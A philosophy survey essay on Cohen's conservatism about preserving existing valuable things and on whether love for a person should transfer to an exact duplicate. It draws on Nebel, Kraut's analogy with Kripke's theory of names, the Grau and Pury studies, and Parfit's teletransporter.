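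The third idea is that people must accept some things as given. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) reproduces Cohen's example of a man who keeps replacing defective bits of his flesh, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial substitutes. Cohen finds this ghastly, and suggests that it is because people should take certain things as they come. He says less about this idea than about the other two, but McPherson thinks they depend on it, since the world as people find it includes both the valuable things and their own attachments.

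### A thing worth 10 and a replacement worth 12

Suppose a bronze statue is worth 10, and a sculptor could melt it down to make one worth 12. These figures include all the costs and everything that makes either statue valuable. A maximiser, who always chooses the outcome with the most value, melts the old statue. Total value rises by 2, and the maximiser sees nothing to regret.

Bader (2013), reviewing Cohen's *Finding Oneself in the Other*, puts Cohen's alternative into a formula. We should replace x with y only if

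y − x > Δ(x),

where Δ(x) is the extra weight x has because it exists. If the old statue's extra weight is 3, the gain of 2 is too small and the statue should stay. A replacement would have to be worth more than 13. But if the extra weight is only 1, even Cohen's conservative should melt the statue.

Cohen did not say how much value someone may give up to keep a valuable thing. Harry Brighouse (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes a draft in which Cohen asks readers not to expect him to say how far the conservative truth should guide practice when it conflicts with other truths. His view therefore allows someone to give up some value, but we cannot tell from it whether 2 units out of 12 is too much.

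Some limits are clearer. Nobody has a reason of this kind to keep a house key once a better key is available. According to Pugh and colleagues, Cohen held that justice always overrides the bias. Sass adds that a town may have to clear a historic building for a vital hospital, or replace one that is full of asbestos and likely to burn. Even when replacing something is right, Cohen's conservative, unlike the maximiser, would still regret the loss.

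Bader sees a problem with treating the bias as extra value. Suppose the sculptor could make either a statue worth 12 or one worth 14, and every existing statue has an extra weight of 3.

| Existing statue | Possible replacement | Gain | What the formula recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 2 | Keep |
| 10 | 14 | 4 | Replace |
| 12 | 14 | 2 | Keep |

Starting from a statue worth 10, she should make the one worth 14. If she makes the one worth 12 by mistake, the formula then gives it an extra weight of 3, so she no longer has sufficient reason to correct her mistake. Her view of the exchange also changes. Beforehand, she expects to lose 13 (10 + 3) and gain 12, which is a bad bargain. Afterwards, she has lost 13 and gained 15 (12 + 3).

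Bader also asks whether there should be a matching bias against existing bad things. If so, an ugly building worth −10 would count as −13, and replacing it with one worth −12 would look like an improvement. The new building would then count as −15, so one worth −14 would look better still, and the town would get uglier with each replacement. Bader concludes that it is more promising to say existing things have a status people must respect than to give them extra value.

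### Nebel's three explanations

Cohen thinks that people who would trade the statue for a slightly better one care about its value rather than the statue itself. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, agrees that this would be a mistake, but doubts that avoiding it makes anyone a conservative. If you lose a dress that belonged to Diana but gain another of hers that is equally valuable in the same way, you may care about each dress for its own sake and still not have much to regret. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, reports a similar example from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler. Jill, a painter, cares about making particular paintings rather than increasing the total beauty in the world, but she has no special interest in preserving paintings.

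Nebel distinguishes three explanations of the conservative's reasons. *Existential conservatism*, which he attributes to Cohen, holds that if an existing thing has final value, we have reason to preserve it even when something equally or more valuable could replace it. This view seems to give us reason to preserve too many things. A chalk drawing on a pavement can have final value, but nobody has reason to make it last for ever. A pleasant sensation is also good for its own sake, yet we would happily exchange it for a slightly more pleasant one.

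Existential conservatism also has the wrong implication about restoring things. Nebel imagines that All Souls admits undergraduates, hosts children's birthday parties and becomes a Christian rock record label, and that the fellows can then reverse these changes. A conservative would surely want them to. But the altered college is now the existing one, so if it still has some final value, existential conservatism implies that the fellows have a reason to preserve it and no reason to bring back the old one.

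Nebel takes *attitudinal conservatism* from Scheffler. On this view, valuing a thing partly means seeing reasons to protect it, and if the thing is worth valuing, those reasons are real. Valuing also requires attachment, which requires acquaintance. The fellows know their college, but they cannot yet be attached to one that does not exist. This explains why they favour the old college and why they might want it back soon after losing it. It also explains why people don't cling to passing sensations, since they rarely become attached to them.

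Nebel's main objection is that this explanation leaves out too much. Someone who does not value opera still has some reason not to let it disappear. The harm to people who love opera could explain that reason, but not the reason people would have to save a great ecosystem that nobody had learned to appreciate. And if valuing requires acquaintance, nobody can value a distant planet or a wilderness that no human has visited. We also can't easily say that people remain acquainted with lost things through memory, because people can form detailed thoughts of future things too, and those might then give them just as much reason to create something new.

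Nebel's own proposal is *object-affecting conservatism*. Some things are worth caring about for their own sakes, and if we care about something in this way, we have reason to want things to go well for it. Being ground up is bad for a sculpture, so we have reason to prevent it. We have no matching reason to create a new sculpture for its own sake, because a sculpture that never exists can't be worse off. Pleasure is no exception, because we care about it for the sake of the person who feels it.

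This explains why we should treat an existing thing differently from a possible one, but only if things can be good or bad for a statue or a college. Nebel is inclined to think they can, but leaves the question open. Quigley also doubts that the proposal handles restoration. The record-label version of All Souls is plainly worse than the old college, so even a maximiser would reverse the changes. The case is harder if the new college is slightly better than the one it replaced. If both are worth caring about for their own sakes, it is hard to see why the fellows should destroy the new one to restore the old one.

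Quigley prefers a looser version of Scheffler's explanation, based on familiarity. The fellows have put years of attention into the old college, and their attachment to it does not end on the day it closes. At first they have reason to bring it back, but that reason weakens as they get used to the new one. Quigley accepts that someone who has spent years designing a dream house can be attached to it before anyone builds it. So on this account, people can have a "conservative" attachment to something that has never existed.

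### Whether the history is doing the work

A maximiser can also reply that the old statue was never worth only 10. Sass sets out this reply for consequentialists, who hold that an act is right if no alternative would produce more value. They can count history as a source of final value. The traditions of All Souls may be valuable for their own sake and also good for morale. If we count both, the old college may be worth more than the reformed one, in which case the fellows can keep it without any bias towards what exists.

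Stipulating that the old building is worth less doesn't help much. Readers may accept this and still feel that the building should stay because it is more valuable by their ordinary standards. A variation on Pugh and colleagues' statue example also suggests that history matters more than existence. They imagine that Michelangelo could make a more beautiful *Eve* by destroying his *David*, which most people would want to forbid. But suppose he makes *Eve* from leftover material and immediately sees how to turn it into something better. There seems to be much less reason to stop him, although *Eve* exists just as much as *David* does.

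Sass nevertheless ends up defending the conservative, by comparing reasons to preserve a thing with reasons to create it. A town has a cathedral and could replace it with a theme park. In another version, the site is empty and the town could build either the park or a similar cathedral, which would have acquired the same historical significance by the time the park got through its permits. Someone might keep the cathedral in the first case and build the park in the second. Sass represents this pattern with illustrative weights:

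| | Reason to create it | Reason to preserve it |
|---|---|---|
| Cathedral | 90 | 98 |
| Theme park | 95 | 95 |

The town has more reason to keep an existing cathedral (98) than to build the park (95), but on an empty site it has more reason to build the park (95) than a cathedral (90). If the reason to create a thing measures its value, the park is more valuable, yet the town is right not to replace the cathedral with it. Sass suggests that destroying the cathedral would show disrespect for a heritage people already share, whereas not building one would not. This explains a bias towards only *some* existing things, because it appeals to their history. It therefore protects the statue made this morning less than Cohen wanted.

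O'Brien (2021), in *Conservatism Reconsidered*, tries to separate existence from everything else. He takes Cohen's thesis to be that there is a reason to preserve some valuable things even if more valuable things could replace them. He argues that Cohen's own examples do not support the thesis over rival views of value, but that a pair of "mirrored histories" does, at least for people who share Cohen's attitude. Quigley describes two histories in which time has no beginning or end. In the first, a valuable thing has always existed until a certain moment, when it ceases to exist. In the second, the same thing comes into existence at that moment and lasts for ever. It exists for equally long in both, but is destroyed only in the first. If you prefer the second history, and not because you would enjoy the thing yourself, you may have the attitude Cohen describes.

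Quigley grants that the example may isolate such an attitude, but doubts that such an abstract preference explains why people are so reluctant to give things up. This doubt seems right, because someone who is indifferent between the two histories might still fight hard for the college.

### Status quo bias

*Status quo bias* is a tendency to prefer the existing state of affairs just because it exists. Cohen's conservative looks like an example, because her choice depends on where she happened to start. She keeps the statue worth 10 when a sculptor offers one worth 12, but she would have kept the better statue if it had existed first. In *Order and the Reason to be Conservative*, Bushnell (2022) says that recent political philosophy on conservatism has concentrated on possible justifications for this bias. Matthes's charge that any unjustified preference for a particular thing is mere bias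 applies here too.

The conservative can reply that her reluctance is selective, since she would readily swap one banknote for another. Sass contrasts two cases. In one, a company replaces an office with a slightly better one. In the other, an artist paints over a good picture to make a great one. We would find it odd if an executive grieved for the office, but it would be unkind to reproach an art lover who cried over the lost picture. A general reluctance to change would not explain this difference. But a prejudice can also be selective, so the reply doesn't show that the conservative is right.

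Quigley takes the worry seriously, because even a good description of the conservative disposition leaves open whether people should try to get rid of it. He finds a justification for the disposition in Cohen's third idea. Someone always ready to exchange a home or a spouse for a better one is likely to be miserable, even if most of the exchanges succeed, so it is good for people to accept some of what they have. They must mostly do this without calculating how content it will make them, because constant comparison spoils contentment.

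In its simplest form, though, this argument justifies having attachments but not any particular one. If contentment were all that mattered, a drug that painlessly moved the fellows' affection to the new college would solve their problem. Quigley allows other justifications, such as that accepting what one has is a virtue. Anyone who thinks the drug would leave out something important needs one of those justifications or a reason based on the college itself.

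### The college under a new description

Now suppose that one of the fellows, who used to think of All Souls as a single thing, comes to believe that there are only people, buildings, documents and patterns of behaviour. Only her ontology has changed, so nobody has replaced anything. If some combination of these items is what she had been calling the college all along, it is the existing college redescribed, and she still has all her reasons to preserve it. If she instead settles on something that merely does what the college did, it is a replacement, and on Cohen's view she should not prefer it to the college unless it is much better.

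Functional recovery ignores this distinction because it selects whatever serves the old end, whether or not it is the old thing. Cohen's view gives her a reason to look for the college itself first, but no way to recognise it. Suppose the reformer proposes to sell the buildings and move the fellows, with all their customs, to a new campus. The move destroys the college if the college is essentially the buildings, but only relocates it if the college is the fellows and their customs. Both candidates already exist and are valuable, so Cohen's first idea gives her a reason to preserve each. This doesn't help her choose between them, because if the buildings are worth 10 and the fellowship 12, an extra weight of 3 for each makes them 13 and 15, and the difference is still 2. The same is true of the museum's Vermeer and its copy once both are hanging on the wall.

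The idea behind the eraser is more selective. Many erasers exist, but only one went everywhere with Cohen. To find it again in a new ontology, he would need to trace both himself and their shared past, much as the granddaughter has to trace her grandmother as well as the ring. The fellow's acquaintance with All Souls might help her in a similar way. She has dined there for twenty years, and what she learns about people and patterns of behaviour is about the thing she has known all that time. That rules out an institute the reformer has yet to found, but it doesn't settle whether she values the buildings or the fellowship, because she knows both.

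Pugh and colleagues quote Cohen's wish that All Souls should remain "what (but not therefore exactly *as*) it is", by which he means that it should keep its identity in a loose social and cultural sense. They suggest that changes preserve this identity when they are "organic", which roughly means that they keep enough of the college's form and function to preserve people's sense of its heritage. On their account, installing electricity preserved the college's identity, even if it took only a week, but turning the chapel into a gym would not, nor would putting a glass tower in the main quad, however slowly the builders worked. They admit that "organic" change is hard to define.

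Even so, she can use it to test her candidates. The college has outlasted all its early fellows, so it cannot simply be its current members. It has also gained buildings over the centuries, so it cannot be a fixed set of buildings. The best candidate is probably a continuing body of people and customs in a place that they have gradually altered. That description fits the college's past, but it makes the reformer's proposal a borderline case, because the people and customs have never been without the place.

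She also has to settle the question before she can apply Nebel's proposal, because what is good for the college depends on what the college is. A leaking roof harms a building but may do little harm to a body of customs. She may also be unable to reverse a wrong decision. If she accepts the move and later decides that the buildings were essential, the college on the new campus will be an existing valuable thing, and existential conservatism will give her a reason to keep it. On Quigley's account, she would still have some reason to go back, but it would weaken each year as she got used to the new place.

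## A loved person and an exact duplicate

The fellow's twenty years at All Souls gave her a reason to prefer that college to a better one she had never known. Most people are even less willing to exchange someone they love, and would refuse even an exact duplicate. Grau's *Irreplaceability and Unique Value* introduces the subject with a dog called Missy, whose wealthy owners wanted to clone her in a $2.3 million research project. They accepted that the new dog would not be Missy, but they wanted the closest possible duplicate so that after her death they could go on loving what had been lovable about her.

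Grau thinks the owners weren't sentimental enough, though some critics called them too sentimental. If they could transfer their love to any dog with the same shiny coat and playful temper, perhaps they loved those traits but not Missy. He imagines her complaining that she doesn't deserve to be treated like a toaster oven, which people replace with another that does the same job. Her owners had in effect followed functional recovery.

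A clone has the original's genes but not her memories, so Grau also describes a closer copy, this time of a person. A friend you love deeply is about to move to a planet just like Earth, where she will live the same life just as successfully. You will never hear from her again. An exact duplicate, made just before she leaves, will take over her job and her lunches with you. Nobody suffers and you will notice no difference, yet Grau expects most people to find the plan disturbing. Anyone who doesn't can imagine leaving instead, while their friend carries on contentedly with a duplicate of them.

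The case is just as disturbing with a husband instead of a friend. Suppose Nadia is married to Tom, and a machine has made a second man who has the same body and character as Tom and seems to remember their wedding.

### Too many reasons or none

If we ask Nadia why she loves Tom, she will probably mention some of his qualities. He is funny, he is kind, and he is patient with her mother. That answer leads to a puzzle:

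1. Nadia has reason to love Tom because of his qualities.
2. If certain qualities give her reason to love one person, they give her as much reason to love anyone else who has them, and more reason to love anyone who has them to a higher degree.
3. The duplicate has the same qualities, and some stranger has them to a higher degree.
4. So Nadia has as much reason to love the duplicate as Tom, and more reason to love the stranger.

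Nadia finds the conclusion absurd. But if she gives up the first premise, nothing about Tom seems to make him a better object of love than anybody else. If she gives up the second, she is treating kindness as a reason to love Tom but not another kind man, which isn't how reasons usually work. Díez and Iacona (2021) contrast love with fear in *Love, Reasons, and Replaceability*. If a shark's strong jaws justify a swimmer's fear, another shark with equally strong jaws justifies the same fear.

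In *The Individual as an Object of Love* (2023), Saunders and Stern draw on earlier lists to set out six difficulties for the view that love responds to a person's qualities. Three arise because people can share qualities. If Nadia loves Tom for his qualities, everyone who saw his merits would have to love him, she would have to love everyone like him, and she ought to leave him when someone better came along. The other three arise because a person seems to be more than a list of qualities. No list could oblige her to love him, she ought to stop loving him when his qualities fade, and even while they last she would love only the qualities. Pascal accepted this last point. As Grau recounts, he observed that smallpox can destroy a woman's beauty, and with it a man's love for her, without killing her, and he concluded that we love only people's qualities and never the people themselves.

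We could weaken the second premise and say that qualities permit love without requiring it. Nadia could then refuse the duplicate without being irrational. But Kreft (2022), in *Irreplaceability and the Desire-Account of Love*, points out that she could also accept him without making any mistake, and this seems incompatible with love. Kreft imagines parents who receive an offer to exchange their small daughter, Ada, for another child, Eva. Eva has everything they value in Ada and sleeps better. Ada will flourish in her new family and is too young to realise what is happening. If the parents agreed because they judged Eva's qualities to be better overall, we would doubt that they loved Ada.

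Díez and Iacona, who discuss only romantic love, are more cautious about such intuitions. They agree that reasons to love one person are not always reasons to love another with the same qualities, but they don't think it is always wrong to change whom one loves. If the Capulets secretly replaced Juliet with a replica overnight, Romeo would love the replica until he found out. They think there is no clear intuitive answer to whether he would then have reasons to love her. That is fair, since nobody has had to make such a choice. But the same puzzle arises without duplicates, when a person is offered somebody slightly kinder or funnier than the one they love.

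Saunders and Stern look for an answer in Hegel's view of how individuals are related to their properties. They suggest that people love a particular person's way of being funny rather than humour in general. This may help with the stranger, whose jokes are better but different. It is less clear that it helps with the duplicate, who is funny in exactly Tom's way, unless "Tom's way" already means the humour that belongs to Tom alone.

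### Williams on person-types and Parfit's reply

In *Are Persons Bodies?* (1970), Bernard Williams considered what it would be like to accept a duplicate of a loved person. He imagined that technicians could print any number of people from one stored pattern, called Mary Smith. Someone who loved one of these women only because she was a Mary Smith would really love the type, and each woman would matter to him only as an example of it. Williams compared this to loving an opera. A person who longs to hear *The Marriage of Figaro* will go to a poor provincial performance rather than hear none, and this lover would likewise visit a run-down Mary Smith nearby rather than see none. Williams thought that much of what we call loving a person would start to break down in such a world.

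Derek Parfit accepted a version of the exchange in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), but he did not think it turned love into love of a type. He imagined being in love with Mary Smith, who uses a machine to make a Replica of herself. Grau (2010), in *Love and History*, quotes his view that he ought to love the Replica, and that if he did not, it "could only be for one of several bad reasons". Parfit agreed that ordinary love does not transfer to anyone with the same qualities. It concerns a particular person's continually changing mental life, and mutual love involves a shared history. Mary's identical twin could not take her place, because the twin had no part in that history. But the Replica seems to remember all of it and carries on the same mental life.

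So Parfit's lover need not visit the run-down Mary Smith, who may have come from the same pattern but has lived a separate life. This is a good answer to Williams. Parfit's view would also give Nadia a clear way to respond if her picture of the world changed, which is to find whatever mental life continues the one she knew. But the duplicate meets that condition as well as Tom does. Grau objects that the duplicate has only a simulated history, since he has the features Tom acquired by living through the marriage but did not live through it himself. Parfit could accept this and ask why it should matter. He thinks it doesn't, for reasons that come from his theory of what persons are.

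### Relationship, personhood, caring and desire

Other philosophers have tried to explain why love should not transfer. Niko Kolodny argued in *Love as Valuing a Relationship* (2003) that to love someone is partly to believe that one has a valuable kind of relationship with them, such as a friendship, a marriage or a family tie. Nadia's reason to love Tom is then their shared past, which will remain even if he stops being funny. This reason does not apply to the duplicate, who has just come out of the machine and has no past with her, whatever he seems to remember. On Kolodny's account, if Nadia's ontology changed, she should look for the other party to the relationship, so the new ontology would have to represent the marriage as well as the man.

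Kreft objects that the value seems to lie in the kind of relationship, and that other people could provide another of the same kind. Parents who lose a child and later have a second have another parental relationship just as valuable as the first. Although the second relationship may make up for the loss of the first, the second child doesn't make up for the loss of the first child. Díez and Iacona use an imaginary couple, Alf and Betty, who painted their house together, to raise a related problem. It isn't obvious that Alf would love any other woman who had painted a house with him. He could reply that nobody else painted that house with him that summer, but then he has to decide how much detail to include when describing their history, as the museum did with its Vermeer.

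David Velleman argued in *Love as a Moral Emotion* (1999) that love and respect are both responses to a person's value as what Kant called an end in itself. Respecting someone means acknowledging that value, while loving them means actually seeing it in the way they walk and talk, and so losing some of one's emotional defences. Everyone has this value, but people aren't interchangeable, because the value rules out replacing one person who has it with another. The duplicate is a person too, so neither he nor Tom can replace the other.

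This gives Nadia a good reason not to trade people, but very little help in finding Tom. On Velleman's account, she would look for persons in a new ontology, and both men would qualify. Krishek (2022), in *The Focus of Love*, similarly worries that the beloved's particularity gets lost when love responds to a universal quality. Lord, in *Of Soulmates and Old Spouses*, keeps the Kantian idea that everyone has a feature that makes them lovable, but argues that particular qualities can still be reasons for love. That could explain why Nadia loves Tom and not her dentist, but the duplicate has Tom's particular qualities too. Kreft objects that Velleman cannot explain why Nadia would grieve for Tom in a way that a respectful stranger would not.

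In *The Reasons of Love* (2004), Harry Frankfurt denied that love needs reasons. He thought that to love someone is to care unconditionally about their existence and well-being as a final end. This caring creates reasons to act, but it doesn't rest on a judgement that the beloved is worth more than other people. On this view, no quality could oblige Nadia to transfer her love, because her love was never a response to qualities. Grau reports that Frankfurt imagined meeting an exact duplicate of his daughter. Frankfurt was unsure how he would react, but he was certain he would not conclude that he had been wrong to love his daughter as he did, as if his love had depended on assuming that nobody else was quite like her.

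If Nadia's ontology changed, Frankfurt would tell her to keep caring about whatever she cared about before. This is sound advice once she knows what that was, but it gives her little to say about what went wrong if her feelings move to the duplicate. She could say that she had abandoned one of her own final ends. Kreft thinks this leaves something out, because if Ada's parents accepted the exchange in a moment of confusion, they would later feel guilty towards Ada, and not only that they had failed themselves.

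Kreft proposes that love is a desire for the beloved as a person, meaning a desire for an open-ended "deep conversation" with them as an independent thinker and agent. In such a conversation, two people try to understand and develop each other's view of what is true and good. It needn't involve many words, and a parent and child looking at a beetle in the grass together may be having one. Kreft agrees with Velleman that persons as such are irreplaceable, and this irreplaceability explains why Ada's parents feel guilty. The desire for deep conversation explains the lover's grief, because the lover is personally injured when the conversation ends.

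The duplicate could continue Tom's side of the conversation perfectly from wherever Tom had stopped. If Nadia wanted only the conversation, the duplicate would be enough. Kreft would answer that she wants it with Tom, who is irreplaceable, as every person is. But then the duplicate falls short because Tom is a particular person, not because of the conversation. Kreft's account still usefully limits what could succeed Tom in a new ontology. The successor would need its own perspective, so a complete record of Tom's life would not qualify.

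Kreft distinguishes the way a person is irreplaceable to everybody from the way they are irreplaceable to someone who loves them. In the 2025 conference talk *Why The Rose Matters*, Villalba Cuesta draws a similar distinction between kinds of irreplaceable value. The talk starts with Antoine de Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*, whose hero thinks his rose is unique until he finds a garden with five thousand others. Everyone has reasons to preserve a Stradivarius, but only the prince has such reasons to preserve this rose. Bradford had suggested that the two values might differ only in amount. Villalba Cuesta argues that they differ in kind, because the rose is good *for* the prince. He needs it, and it makes him feel secure.

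This seems right about grief, since a widow's loss differs from a museum's in more than size. But an object could also make someone feel secure by resembling another. If someone replaced the rose overnight and the prince felt just as secure the next day, functional recovery would pick out the new rose. Villalba Cuesta could reply that the security has to come from the rose the prince tended. That rules out the substitute, but by identifying the rose through its past.

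### Kraut's analogy with names

On another view, Tom's qualities matter to Nadia's love but don't justify it. Rønnow-Rasmussen (2007), in *Love, Value and Supervenience*, contrasts love with admiration. When we admire someone for her courage, her courage makes her admirable, but when we love someone courageous, her courage may only help to identify the person we love. People who fall out of love still know whom they used to love. Grau (2015), in *L'amour*, similarly says that Lincoln's pen matters because of its history, whereas a loved person's history matters because she does, and because it distinguishes her from a duplicate.

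If qualities neither justify the love nor settle whom it is for, something else must connect it to one person. Robert Kraut's *Love De Re* (1986) takes a model for this connection from the philosophy of language. *De re* means "about the thing", as opposed to about whatever fits a description. On an older theory of names, a speaker refers to someone by associating the name with a description that fits only that person. Saul Kripke argued against this in *Naming and Necessity* (1980). Suppose John's only belief about the logician Kurt Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, but in fact a man called Schmidt found the proof and Gödel stole it. On the description theory, John is talking about Schmidt when he uses the name "Gödel". Kripke thought it obvious that John is talking about Gödel and has a false belief about him.

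Kripke's alternative is that a causal chain connects a name to its bearer. As Kamp (2022) explains in *The Links of Causal Chains*, a name starts with something like a baptism and then spreads through the community. John got the name from a teacher, who got it from somebody else, in a chain that goes back to people who knew Gödel. The name can therefore still refer to Gödel when John uses it, even if everything John believes about him is false. Kripke called names "rigid" because they stay with the same individual rather than switching to an exact duplicate. Kraut thought that love for a particular person is rigid in the same way. Nadia may have noticed Tom because he was funny, but her love is now for the man she noticed. By contrast, someone who wants a stapler will take anything that fits the description.

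Grau quotes a joke by the philosopher David Cockburn about applying the description theory to love. A father who doesn't know his son well might find that another boy better fits his description of his son. On this theory, it would then be misplaced for him to feel distress when the boy who lives in his house suffers.

Now consider an attachment whose object turns out to be quite different from what people thought, such as a woman's fondness for a bright light that her father showed her in the western sky:

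1. One evening her father points to the light and gives it a name. She becomes fond of it.
2. He tells her that it is a small fire fixed to a crystal sphere that turns around the Earth.
3. For years she looks for it at dusk and talks about it. What she thinks and says goes back, through memory and further sightings, to what she saw that evening.
4. She then learns an astronomy that has no crystal spheres, and no fires attached to them.
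5. If her attachment is to whatever fits her father's description, it now has no object. If she settles for the closest fit, she may have to choose a lamp on the ceiling of a planetarium.
6. If her attachment is to whatever stood at the start of the chain, she can ask the new astronomy what sent the light that reached her that evening. The answer is Venus.
7. She gives up her beliefs about the fire and the sphere, and keeps her fondness for the same thing.

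She uses the new theory to describe what she encountered in the past, without asking what the light was for. Nadia could do the same with Tom, and this would exclude the duplicate, who did not exist when she fell in love. The method works only if the new ontology represents those encounters and makes it possible to trace what she encountered to the present.

The chain determines what an attitude is about, but not whether to keep it. When John learns that the proof was Schmidt's, he still uses "Gödel" to refer to Gödel, but he should admire Schmidt instead. Rønnow-Rasmussen's distinction explains why, since the proof justified John's admiration and he should therefore admire whoever produced it. If Gödel's wife had learned of the theft, she would not have had the same reason to love Schmidt instead, though she might have stopped loving Gödel.

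### Rorty's criticism and Grau's reply

Amélie Rorty replied to Kraut the same year. She quoted Yeats's poem in which a woman learns that only God could love her for herself alone and not for her yellow hair. Rorty thought that people who want to be loved for themselves are really worried about whether the love will last. In her view, the best love is "dynamically permeable": each person changes through loving the other, and then sees and loves the other differently. She gave the example of a couple, Louis and Ella, and said Louis would be a lunatic to love Ella at sixty in exactly the way he had at twenty. She thought a rigid love would ignore such changes or try to prevent them.

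Grau replies that she confuses three things that "rigid" could mean. A love might be for a person and not for their qualities, it might survive any change in them, or it might require that they never change. Kraut meant only that love is for a person, and he wrote that "Every love has its limits." Grau adds that someone who loves only a set of qualities has more reason to want their partner to stay the same, since any change could remove what they love.

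He also separates the wish to be loved for oneself from the wish for love to last. Someone with a month to live might not mind that a new love will be brief, yet still care whether he is loved for himself or for his remarkable skill at croquet. This seems to refute Rorty's claim that the two wishes are the same. Her observation about Louis still holds, but it doesn't conflict with Kraut's view, because Louis can keep loving the same woman while his way of loving her changes.

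The dispute also shows that an appeal to history can really be an appeal to function. Hugh LaFollette, who developed Rorty's approach, wrote that Jane would not drop her friend Sarah for Ruth, who has similar traits, because Jane and Sarah share experiences and have settled ways of getting along. Grau points out that an exact duplicate of Sarah would seem to remember those experiences and would get along with Jane just as well. The past matters on LaFollette's approach only for what it makes possible now and in future, so the approach can explain why Jane should refuse to replace Sarah with Ruth, but not with the duplicate.

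Someone like Parfit may still ask what justifies caring about the past in the way Kraut describes. Grau answers that nothing more basic does. He considers it a natural concern, neither rational nor irrational, that people use to justify other things. He quotes Mark Johnston's remark that wanting the world to go better has no further justification either. This puts Parfit and Kraut on a more equal footing, but it doesn't show that either is right. A person could also find it natural to love the duplicate.

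### Names and duplicates in an experiment

In *Attitudes Towards Reference and Replaceability*, Grau and Pury (2013) looked for a link between people's views on duplicates and their views on names. They recruited participants online, and 162 completed the questionnaire. It began with a story in which Gödel stole a proof that Schmidt had discovered, and asked whom John is talking about when he uses the name "Gödel". Grau and Pury classified the 96 people who chose the man who stole the proof as Kripkeans, and the 66 who chose the man who discovered it as descriptivists.

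Participants then imagined replacing a loved one, a pet, an acquaintance such as a waiter, and a pair of shoes with a perfect machine-made duplicate. The human and animal duplicates had all the original's memories and traits, and in every case the original would be destroyed, painlessly if it was alive. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to feel the same way about the duplicate and how appropriate that would be. For a loved one, Kripkeans rated the likelihood at 2.4 on average and descriptivists at 3.1.

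The Kripkeans' lower ratings supported the hypothesis. A later attempt to repeat the study in Lithuania, with 387 participants, found a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.092). Machery, Grau and Pury (2020), in *Love and Power*, argued that the Lithuanian study was too small to detect a weak effect reliably. They ran a larger one with 715 people in or from the United States. The table gives the average ratings of appropriateness in the original study and the larger American one.

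| Duplicate of | Kripkeans, 2013 | Descriptivists, 2013 | Kripkeans, 2020 | Descriptivists, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A loved one | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| A pet | 3.0 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| An acquaintance | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| A pair of shoes | 5.3 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 5.1 |

In the larger study, the difference for loved ones was again statistically significant, but the difference for pets was not. Combining all three studies, Machery and colleagues estimated the effect for loved ones at about 0.23 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen Kripkean would give a lower rating than a randomly chosen descriptivist about 57 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no link.

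So there is probably a real link, but it is weak. The labels may also be too neat, because they depend on a single question. FORRT's *Semantics, cross-cultural style*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, quotes a 2020 study by Islam and Baggio, which found that people who don't give causal answers to such questions don't consistently follow the description theory either. Each story also included the destruction of the original, so some participants may have given low ratings because the killing upset them.

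The ratings differ much more between rows than between groups. Both groups rated a duplicate loved one at least two points below duplicate shoes, and below the middle of the scale. Even people who think names follow descriptions mostly don't think love should. Kraut's analogy may therefore describe how love works for many people who would reject Kripke's theory of names.

### Chains with more than one end

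A causal chain can lead back to nothing, if the person at the other end never existed, or it can shift from one thing to another. Grau mentions Kripke's example of "Santa Claus", a name that probably first referred to a historical saint and now refers to a fictional figure, although each generation learned it from the one before.

Something similar could happen to Nadia. Suppose the duplicate secretly took Tom's place one night. The next morning her love is still for Tom, and she mistakes the duplicate for him. But if she never finds out and they spend the next thirty years together, most of what she remembers and cares about in "Tom" will come from the duplicate. It is then no longer clear that she loves only the original Tom, or that she ever stopped loving him. The chain has two sources, and Kraut's analogy doesn't determine how much each should count. It also doesn't settle whom she would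 love if one person divided into two, since, as Grau notes, both would share the whole earlier history.

A chain can also end at several things at once. When the father pointed at the evening sky, the light came from Venus, from its sunlit side, and from the clouds that cover it. Philosophers of language call this the *qua* problem, from the Latin for "as". To settle which of these he named, we have to know what kind of thing he meant to name, so we still need a description, though a much less detailed one than "a small fire fixed to a crystal sphere".

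The word "man" normally settles, unnoticed, what Nadia loves when she loves Tom. But she might adopt an ontology that doesn't treat men as basic and instead describes an organism, a brain and a stream of experiences. The chain from her love leads back to all three, because all three were there when she met him, so it doesn't settle which of them she loves. She can still rule out the duplicate, because he wasn't there.

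## A loved person after a new theory of what persons are

Nadia could rule out the duplicate because he was a second man, who had not been at her wedding. Now suppose there is no duplicate, and only her idea of what a person is has changed. She grew up believing that Tom was a soul living in a body. After reading some neuroscience and philosophy, she thinks that there are no souls, and that a person consists of a body, a brain and a long series of connected thoughts and experiences. Nothing has happened to Tom. But her new picture of the world doesn't include the soul she thought she had married, and she wonders whether her love should transfer to anything it does include. Asking what purpose the soul served doesn't help, because she loved Tom for his own sake.

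### Parfit's reductionism

In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit calls views like Nadia's new one *reductionist*. On such a view, a person's existence just consists in the existence of a body and the occurrence of various thoughts, experiences and other events. The main rival view is that each of us is a *Cartesian ego*, an indivisible mental thing that either exists or doesn't, with nothing in between. Parfit thinks this might have been true, but that we have no good evidence for it and some evidence against it.

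Some reductionists say that persons simply are bodies, which Parfit finds too simple. If we melt down a bronze statue, we destroy the statue but not the lump of bronze, so the two can't be the same thing, even though the statue never existed separately from the bronze. He thinks a person likewise differs from a body without existing separately from it. Other reductionists, including some Buddhist writers, deny that there are any persons at all. Parfit agrees that there were never any witches, only persecuted women, but he thinks it would be a mistake to say that there were never any persons. So Nadia can say that she still has a husband and has learned what he consists of.

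Parfit's most famous example is the teletransporter. A traveller on Earth presses a button, and a machine records the exact state of all his cells and destroys his body. It sends the information by radio to Mars, where another machine makes a perfect copy out of new organic material. The man who wakes up on Mars seems to remember pressing the button. Some people think the traveller has taken the fastest route to Mars, while others think he has died and a replica has taken his place. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit adds a New Scanner that records the traveller's body without destroying it. The traveller walks out, still on Earth, and the attendant tells him that if he waits an hour he can talk to himself on Mars by intercom. Few people would say that the man on Mars is the traveller in this version, and that may make them less sure that he is the traveller in the first version.

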